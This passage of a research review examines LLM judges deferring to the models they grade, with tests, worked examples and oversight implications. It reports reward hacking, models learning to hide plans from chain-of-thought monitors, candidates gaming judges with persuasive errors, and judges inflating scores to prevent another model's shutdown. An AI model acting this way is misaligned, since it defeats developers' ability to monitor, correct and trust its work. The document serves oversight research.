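| With reasoning, outcome B | 25% | 80% | 1.5 | −0.1 |

In outcome A, only the judge's threshold has moved. In outcome B, the judge accepts more wrong answers but no more correct ones, so its sensitivity has fallen. A developer who tested only wrong answers would see the same 15-point rise in acceptance in both cases.

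Chen and colleagues show how this works with real data, although their judges became too strict rather than too lenient. As the account of the assistant's checks grew more detailed, the judges' accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because their threshold, c, became stricter, rising from 0.9 to 1.6. Their ability, measured by d', rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.7.

When judges rejected a bad recommendation, they correctly named the requirement that the restaurant failed in 98% of cases. A deference test should also ask the judge to identify the mistake, because a judge that rejects most of what it sees will catch many errors by luck.

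If a judge accepts none of the wrong answers, d' can't be calculated because z(0) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, which turns 0 out of 200 into 0.5 out of 201.

Asking the grader for a confidence rating as well as a verdict gives more information. Cacioli explains that each confidence level acts as its own threshold, so the researcher can compare sensitivity at several levels of strictness. This only works if the ratings help distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. In the restaurant experiment, however, Qwen3-Next-80B's confidence ratings averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

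Each judge solves a different set of tasks, so the fairest comparison between two judges uses only the tasks that both solve reliably. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns of a related problem with reliability statistics. These divide the real variation in quality between the samples by that variation plus error, so they will be low even for a good judge if all the samples are of similar quality.

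### Candidate strength and the stated author

A test of whether a judge defers less to weaker candidates should give the same tasks to several candidates of different strengths. The comparison should use only tasks that every candidate got wrong at least once, as Zhou and colleagues did.

To test whether the author's supposed standing affects the verdict, the judge should grade each answer with no label, with a label saying that a weaker model wrote it, and with a label saying that a stronger model did, whoever the real author was. The judge is responding to that standing if its verdict on the same text changes with the label. If it defers more to a strong candidate even without labels, something in the text must be the cause.

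Chae and colleagues used this kind of design with the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". They paired sets of story ideas that the judge had rated almost equally without labels, then varied the real source and the stated source independently. They named no models, because a judge might respond to a particular model's reputation.

When the judge compares two answers, the researcher can swap their labels and count how many verdicts change. *The Silent Judge* (2025) calls this the verdict shift rate.

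An average over a few texts can hide large effects of a label on individual texts. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three recent models rate the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. He changed only the stated filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated a document 0.10 points lower on average when the filename named Claude than when it named ChatGPT or Gemini, but that average included a drop of 0.56 for a book excerpt and a rise of 0.75 for an exam answer.

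Each model rated every combination of document and filename 152 times, so these differences aren't random variation between runs. The effect depended on the document, so more repetitions would not have helped. Popov therefore used 90 texts in a second study, with only 12 ratings of each. A deference test should likewise use many tasks and a few runs of each.

The measured effect can also depend on how the judge receives the material. In Popov's main experiment, the filename was part of the prompt, and naming Claude raised Sonnet's rating of the exam answer by 0.69 points. When he uploaded the same document as a file in a different setup, naming Claude lowered the rating by 0.28. This was an informal check with one model and one document, but it is a good reason to run the test in the system where the judge will be used.

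Neither Chae and colleagues nor Popov told judges whether the author was weaker or stronger than the judge, so their results don't show how much being told this would affect judgments.

### Tasks with two defensible readings

Deference to an interpretation needs a different test, because an answer based on another reasonable reading isn't wrong. Suppose a company asks which of its shops did best last year and supplies both sales and profits. The judge answers the question alone ten times and ranks the shops by profit nine times. A candidate then correctly ranks the shops by sales.

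After the judge has graded this answer, the researcher asks it what the question meant. If its reply is still profit and it failed the answer, it has imposed its own reading. If its reply mentions both readings and it passed the answer, it has handled the ambiguity well. If its reply mentions only sales, it has dropped the reading it chose on its own. Only this last result counts as deference, though the verdict itself may be reasonable.

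The judge should also grade an answer that ranks the shops by profit, to measure how often the judge changes its reading without influence from the candidate. Some tasks should include an instruction that rules out one reading, such as "we care about profit", so that accepting a ranking by sales is clearly a mistake.

No published study appears to have run this test, although several have looked at related problems. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a judge has to pick one meaning for terms such as "legitimate viewpoint" when applying a rubric (a list of grading criteria). Different judges pick different meanings. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models checked 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of them as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%, and o3 flagged 35.5%.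 A researcher therefore has to find out which reading each judge prefers before showing it a candidate's answer.

A rubric can also leave open how much each criterion counts. In an example from *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), one answer to a travel question compares two options and their costs, and another gives a single short recommendation. One weighting of the criteria makes the first answer win by 0.70 to 0.30, and another makes the second win by the same margin. The rubric allows both weightings, yet a judge may pick a winner without stating which it used. A candidate could influence which weighting the judge uses, for instance by stressing how concise its answer is.

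People disagree about such cases too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay in which the writer reached the right conclusion and explained the good-faith exception behind it, but did not cite the section of the law. One human examiner gave the answer 1 point and the other two gave it 7 or 8. Three LLM judges scored it just below the two higher marks. A test of interpretation should therefore have several people confirm that both readings are defensible.

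Two existing datasets of ambiguous requests are suitable for measuring deference: Abg-CoQA and Ambrosia, both used in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025). Ambrosia also lists the possible readings. Clear grading instructions might reduce the problem. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) used a separate grading rule for ambiguous questions, and the judge then agreed with a human annotator on every ambiguous question in the sample checked.

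### Asking the question both ways

The developer's own question can sway a judge before the candidate's answer does. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 judges about the same texts in two opposite ways, such as "is this toxic?" and "is this non-toxic?". A consistent judge says yes to one and no to the other. The table shows how often seven of the judges gave the same reply to both:

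| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreak detection | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.4% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 10.2% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
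| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% |

(Jailbreak detection means deciding whether a response gives usable help with something prohibited.)

The larger and newer models were much more consistent, but even the best gave contradictory answers on about one text in 18. Some of these contradictions could be ordinary variation between runs. Qwen 2.5 14B did well on grammar and very badly on toxicity, so a judge that passes this check on one task may fail it on another.

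Whatever the question, the LLaMA judges also answered "yes" more often than the average judge, and the OpenAI judges answered "no" more often. The differences were at most a few percentage points, but a judge that leans towards "yes" seems lenient when asked whether an answer is correct and strict when asked whether it is incorrect.

A deference test can distinguish persuasion from agreeableness by asking the judge both "is this answer correct?" and "is this answer incorrect?". If the candidate's reasoning makes the judge answer yes more often to the first question and less often to the second, it has persuaded the judge that the answer is right. If the judge answers yes more often to both, the reasoning has made it more agreeable without changing its judgment of the answer.

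Hwang and colleagues varied only the wording of the question, mostly by negating it, and tested only in English. Their results don't show how a judge reacts to the framing in a candidate's answer.

### Checking a single verdict

The tests so far measure how a judge behaves on average, but a developer may want to know whether to trust one particular verdict. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) estimates this for panels of judges that choose between two answers. The method doesn't require knowing which answer is correct.

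Their method combines three warning signs. U is high when the panel as a whole has no clear preference. C is high when individual judges are unsure or disagree with what the rest of the panel would predict. S is high when the preference shifts after a small change, such as swapping the order of the answers or giving the judges a stricter rubric. Each sign is a percentile between 0 and 1, relative to other items, and the risk score is:

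risk = 1 − [(1 − U) × (1 − C) × (1 − S)]^(1/3)

In one example, a panel split three to two, and the signs were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754. The risk score was 0.79, and the panel had chosen the wrong answer. In another, every judge chose the same answer, but the preference changed so much under the altered conditions that S was close to 1. The risk score was 0.97, and the unanimous verdict disagreed with the human one.

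Across five benchmarks, the panels were wrong on about 27% of items on average. They were wrong on 14.7% of the half with the lowest risk scores, compared with 17.4% when Ba and colleagues selected half the items using the best simpler measure of uncertainty. The small changes don't account for all of the improvement, since two of the benchmarks had no altered versions.

The same idea can flag possible deference by a single judge. The judge grades each answer with and without the reasoning, and a person reviews the answers where the two verdicts differ. In the invented example, the person would review 38 of the 200 wrong answers and catch 34 of the 50 that the judge accepted after reading the reasoning. The person would not see the other 16, because the judge accepted them both times.

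### Answering first, or grading against a reference

Two common remedies are to have the judge answer the question before it grades, and to give it a reference answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested both in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with correct answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. Six models answered all 200, and people marked each answer three times. Five of the models then acted as judges, with either no reference, their own answer as the reference, or a human-written reference.

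Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the human experts by Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a judge agrees with the experts on 80% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. The table shows κ for judges grading one answer at a time:

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own answer | Could answer: human reference | Couldn't answer: no reference | Couldn't answer: own answer | Couldn't answer: human reference |
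|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. Using their own answers as references didn't clearly help on either set of questions, given the margins of error. A human reference helped every judge, most of all on questions the judge couldn't answer. The small Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did without one.

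Answering the question first worked better when judges had to pick the correct answer from a pair. On questions they could answer, this raised κ from 0.78 to 0.86 for GPT-4o and from 0.67 to 0.88 for Phi-4. On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, κ fell from 0.30 to 0.16, though the margins of error overlap.

"Could answer" means answered correctly on a single attempt, so some of those successes were probably lucky. κ also depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers, so a judge's scores on the two sets of questions aren't strictly comparable.

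Judges grade worse with a wrong reference than with none. The researchers edited the human-written references to reach a wrong conclusion in the same style. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, average κ across the five judges was 0.69 with the human reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong one. The judges failed many correct answers because they didn't match the wrong reference. Occasionally a judge noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it, but when judges accepted an answer despite a wrong reference, it was usually by mistake, for instance because they claimed that the answer and the reference agreed.

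A grader with a reference answer relies on whoever wrote the reference instead of on the candidate. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the references that GPT-4 had written for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

*No Free Labels* measures agreement with experts, not deference, because it never varied how the candidates presented their answers. To find out whether adding the judge's own answer or a reference to the prompt reduces deference, a developer would have to repeat the full test with that addition. The test uses only tasks that the judge solves reliably, so the judge's own answer will nearly always be right and will seem to help more than it would in practice. The developer should also test each addition on tasks that the judge often gets wrong and report those results separately.

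### What the test and the remedies cost

Running the judge can be cheap. Popov paid about $36 for 10,944 ratings by three leading models, or a third of a cent each. At that price, grading 200 wrong and 200 correct answers in three versions each would cost about $4 per run. But his judges returned only a number, and a judge that reasons at length costs far more. The ten solo attempts at each task may also cost more than the grading.

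If the judge answers first, it produces one extra solution per task, which it can reuse for every candidate. If it judges each candidate both with and without the reasoning, the number of verdicts doubles.

Human labor is the larger expense. Krumdick and colleagues' team spent about an hour writing, cleaning and checking each of the 160 finance questions and its reference answer. People may only need to check reference answers that a model has written. When the references were GPT-4o answers that experts had confirmed were correct, average κ was 0.61, not far below the 0.69 with human-written references.

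Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, found that their best LLM judge sometimes matched or beat non-experts while using less than a thousandth of the time and money. They still advise developers to compare a judge with experts in the field before relying on it.

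## What this means for oversight by more capable evaluators

Developers use a judge's verdicts to decide which outputs to keep, which behaviour to reward in training and which transcripts a person should read. Many people hope more capable models can take over much of the grading as AI systems produce more than people can check. If a judge defers to the model it grades, a developer who knows only how capable the judge is will expect more protection than the judge provides.

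### The case for a stronger overseer

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for stronger overseers in his writings on reward engineering and informed oversight. These writings concern reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a reward and gradually learns to act in ways that earn more reward. A game's score can serve as the reward, but open-ended work has no score, so Christiano supposes that a smarter agent, one that makes good decisions, examines what the model did and gives it a reward between 0 and 1.

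Oversight by a more capable evaluator works only if the evaluator knows more than the model about what counts as good work. The model's best guess about its reward is then also its best guess about the real quality of its work, so it can't expect a higher reward for doing anything other than the work it thinks is best.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, puts this more formally. A weak agent A produces an output y, whose real value is U(y), and a stronger agent B gives it the reward B(y). If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, then from A's point of view maximising the reward is the same as maximising the real value. "Efficient" here means roughly that B can make errors, but A cannot predict them and so cannot aim for them.

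The argument needs several things to be true:

- The overseer is more capable than the model.
- The overseer uses that ability to reach its own assessment of the work.
- The overseer has access to what the model knew when it produced the work.
- The overseer's standard of good work is the one the developer intended.

Deference breaks the assumption that a more capable overseer will use its ability when it grades. Persuasive explanations swayed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite even on questions it could answer. Deference also makes the overseer's errors predictable. If confident reasoning makes a passing grade more likely, a model can get more reward by writing confident reasoning.

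Christiano was more concerned about what the overseer knows. In his example, a model asked to draw an original picture copies an existing one with some changes. The model only had to look at one picture, but the overseer would have to compare the result with every existing picture, and being smarter doesn't help much with that. Arbital gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions, where the model hands in only part of a grid. The overseer can solve the puzzle, but its own solutions mostly won't match that part, so it can't tell whether the part belongs to any complete solution.

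One response is to show the overseer how the model arrived at its output. For the Sudoku, the model can provide the full grid, and the overseer only has to check it. Other cases are harder. A commenter on Arbital's entry points out that there may be a short proof that a picture contains a hidden message, but no short proof that it doesn't. The overseer then needs someone to argue against the work as well as for it.

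Seeing more of the candidate's reasoning led judges to accept more wrong answers in several experiments, such as when GPT-4o read DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning. This doesn't refute Christiano's proposal, because he wanted a true account of how the model chose its action, including any attempt to exploit the overseer's blind spots, and a reasoning chain may not be one. Christiano also recognized that a model has mixed incentives when it explains itself, since revealing useful information will sometimes lower its reward.

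An overseer that instead rejected everything it couldn't confirm would block some good actions that work for reasons that are very hard to discover. It could also reject good options in simple cases, as judges did with restaurant recommendations in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

### How developers use model graders

In OpenAI's reinforcement learning, graders are LLMs that read transcripts and give scores that help determine the reward, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a review of an OpenAI analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Graders also help defend against reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by completing a task in an unintended way. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends tuning graders to penalise models that try to exploit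 their test environments. If an agent claims to have fixed a bug but has only edited the test, a grader that accepts the claim would reward the behaviour OpenAI wants it to penalise.

Anthropic uses automated systems to review its own agents' work. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions Anthropic analysed for that month, or at least 21,000. A separate system examines activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which passes about 50 of them to people.

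People therefore see about one flagged transcript in 2,000. These figures include only what the monitors caught, so they don't distinguish harmful transcripts that the automated review cleared from harmless ones. People could estimate how often the review clears harmful transcripts by reading a random sample of those it cleared. If they read 300 and found no problem, the true rate would probably be below 1% (by a common rule of thumb, 3 ÷ 300), though 1% of 100,000 transcripts a week would still be 1,000.

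Models also assess research work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used records such as Slack messages to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It rated the work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI), on a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI. At AL4, the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude reached that level on 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and no area reached AL5.

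Anthropic notes that its own models made these ratings. The same risks apply here, even though this isn't a stronger model grading a weaker one. If the records include Claude's own descriptions of what it did, a rater might accept them, and self-preference might add to the effect. Equal leniency in both months couldn't by itself explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but the rise could be partly an artefact if Claude also wrote more of the records by August. There is no evidence that this happened. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to check key measurements.

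### Why OpenAI hides the reasoning from graders

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express reports that under these guidelines, automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI's reason is that a model could otherwise learn to evade the monitors that read this reasoning.

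Suppose a model writes in its chain of thought that it will fake a test result, and then does so. A monitor that reads the chain can flag the plan. If a grader also reads the chain and lowers the reward, the model might learn to stop faking results, but it might only learn to keep faking them without writing down the plan, and the monitor would then find no sign of it in the chain.

OpenAI wants to protect monitorability, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitors that read the reasoning can be far more effective than those that see only actions and outputs. But according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, researchers worry that this advantage is fragile and that changes in training could remove it.

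Graders have sometimes seen the chain of thought by accident. In an announcement reposted as CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, OpenAI says that a limited amount of accidental grading affected models it had released. It fixed the reward process and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis.

The rule removes one source of influence on the grader, but it doesn't remedy deference. The grader still reads the final output, which can contain an argument or a false claim of success. An ordinary justification was enough to sway Cai and colleagues' judges. Hiding the reasoning can even make a judge more lenient, as it did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded Qwen3-8B's answers.

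The rule is also in tension with Christiano's idea of letting the overseer see how the model works. OpenAI has a monitor read the chain of thought and a separate grader set the reward without seeing it. This avoids rewarding a model for hiding its reasoning, but the grader knows less about the work. A chain of thought that describes a risky action as routine can still mislead the monitor.

### What a judge's mistakes do to a filter

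The simplest use of a judge is as a filter that keeps the answers it accepts and discards the rest. Suppose a candidate gives 1,000 answers and is right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of the correct answers. The table shows what happens if the judge rejects 68% or 17% of the wrong ones, the rates at which Qwen2.5-72B rejected wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B:

| | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept answers that are correct |
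|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Judge rejects 68% of wrong answers | 665 | 96 | 87% |
| Judge rejects 17% of wrong answers | 665 | 249 | 73% |

With the lower rejection rate, the judge improves the answers by only three percentage points and throws away 35 correct ones. In general, if p is the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers accepted and f the false acceptance rate, then:

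share of kept answers that are correct = pa ÷ [pa + (1 − p)f]

The 70% and 95% figures are assumptions, and the difference between the two rejection rates does not measure deference. Only the 68% figure is for a stronger judge grading a weaker candidate.

The invented judge from the worked example shows the effect of deference alone. Its false acceptance rate rose from 10% to 25% when it saw the reasoning. With the same candidate, and with 95% of correct answers accepted either way, 96% of the answers it kept would be correct without the reasoning and 90% with it. The number of wrong answers kept would more than double, from 30 to 75.

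### Why training on the verdicts is worse

Filtering the candidate's answers once doesn't change the candidate, so its next 1,000 answers will contain the same kinds of mistake in the same proportions. Training the candidate on the judge's verdicts makes the answers the judge accepted more likely in future, including the wrong ones.

An invented example shows how this can go. Suppose that 70% of a candidate's answers are correct, 25% are clumsy mistakes and 5% are persuasive mistakes. The judge accepts 80% of the correct answers, 10% of the clumsy mistakes and 90% of the persuasive ones. It accepts persuasive mistakes more often than correct answers because some of the correct answers sound hesitant and the judge fails them for it. In each round of training, the candidate learns to produce the three kinds of answer in the proportions in which the judge accepted them:

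| Rounds of training | Correct | Clumsy mistakes | Persuasive mistakes | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 63% |
| 2 | 91% | 1% | 8% | 80% |
| 10 | 81% | 0% | 19% | 82% |
| 20 | 57% | 0% | 43% | 84% |

At first, training improves the candidate by removing clumsy mistakes. Persuasive mistakes then slowly replace correct answers, and after 20 rounds the candidate is less accurate than at the start. The judge's acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that rate would think the candidate was still improving.

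The outcome depends on which answers the judge favours. If it accepted persuasive mistakes as often as correct answers, the candidate would settle at about 93% correct, because the ratio of correct answers to persuasive mistakes would stay at 70 to 5. The candidate would still be more accurate than before training, but the judge would usually accept its remaining mistakes.

Real training is more complicated than this example. Developers often mix in tasks with checkable answers, which would slow the decline. But reinforcement learning can also lead a model to find new ways to persuade the judge, while the candidate here can only repeat kinds of answers it already gives.

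The candidate can learn to mislead the judge without intending to. A phrase such as "I have verified each step" may become more common merely because answers containing it earned more reward. In that case, inspecting the candidate for a plan to deceive the judge would find nothing, because the pressure comes from training.

### Mistakes that judge and candidate share

A judge may also share the candidate's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measures how much two models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the measure keeps the form of Cohen's κ but subtracts the agreement that the models' accuracy alone would produce.

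Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would choose the same option about 65% of the time. This figure adds 0.8 × 0.8 for the questions both get right to 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 for those where both choose the same wrong option. If they agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

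Goel and colleagues found that LLM judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, which extends self-preference to other models. They also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. A newer judge may therefore solve more problems than the one it replaces but share more of the candidate's remaining mistakes.

Shared mistakes also make a second judge less useful. If two judges each pass 20% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, both will pass only 4%. If they make the same mistakes, both will pass 20%, and the second judge will catch nothing the first missed.

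This complicates one way of making sure that the overseer is more capable than the model it grades. In Christiano's approach, a developer can build the overseer from many copies of an earlier version of the same model, which together have more time to examine the work, instead of using a separate, larger model. Such an overseer may be more capable than the model it grades, but it is likely to share many of that model's mistakes.

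Shared mistakes and deference call for different precautions. Hiding the candidate's reasoning doesn't help when the judge would make the same mistake anyway, but a judge from another developer might catch it. Such a judge can still defer, as GPT-4o's verdicts on DeepSeek's answers show.

### Inflated scores

Deference and shared mistakes both lead a judge to assess work wrongly. A judge could also give a score that doesn't match its assessment. In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley reported that some models gave another model a higher score than its work deserved when a low score would have led to that model being shut down. The researchers called this peer preservation.

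A judge that passes bad work because of the score's consequences can look the same in a table of scores as one that defers to the model it grades. A researcher can tell them apart by varying the wording of the work and the stated consequences separately. The judge is responding to presentation if its verdict changes when only the wording changes, and to the consequences if its verdict changes when only they change.

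The right precaution also depends on why the judge defers. If the judge is protecting another model, rewriting the candidate's answer in a neutral tone wouldn't stop it, but leaving the consequences of the grade out of the prompt might, provided the judge couldn't infer them. Leaving them out wouldn't help if the judge defers because it finds the candidate's argument convincing.

### When the judge is the weaker model

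A developer with the most capable model available has no stronger model to grade it, so the case for a stronger overseer no longer applies. Most of the time, when the judge wrongly passes an answer, it will be because it can't detect the error rather than because it defers to the model it grades.

A weaker supervisor can still be useful. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model trains on labels from a weaker model and then outperforms it. Goel and colleagues found that these gains depend heavily on the two models knowing different things, so similarity is a drawback here too.

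A stronger judge can benefit from working out its own answer before it reads the candidate's, but this is little use to a weaker judge that will probably get the answer wrong. The weaker judge needs evidence that it can check even if it couldn't have produced it, such as the completed Sudoku grid. A full written solution doesn't always provide that, as Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on Qwen3-32B's answers show.
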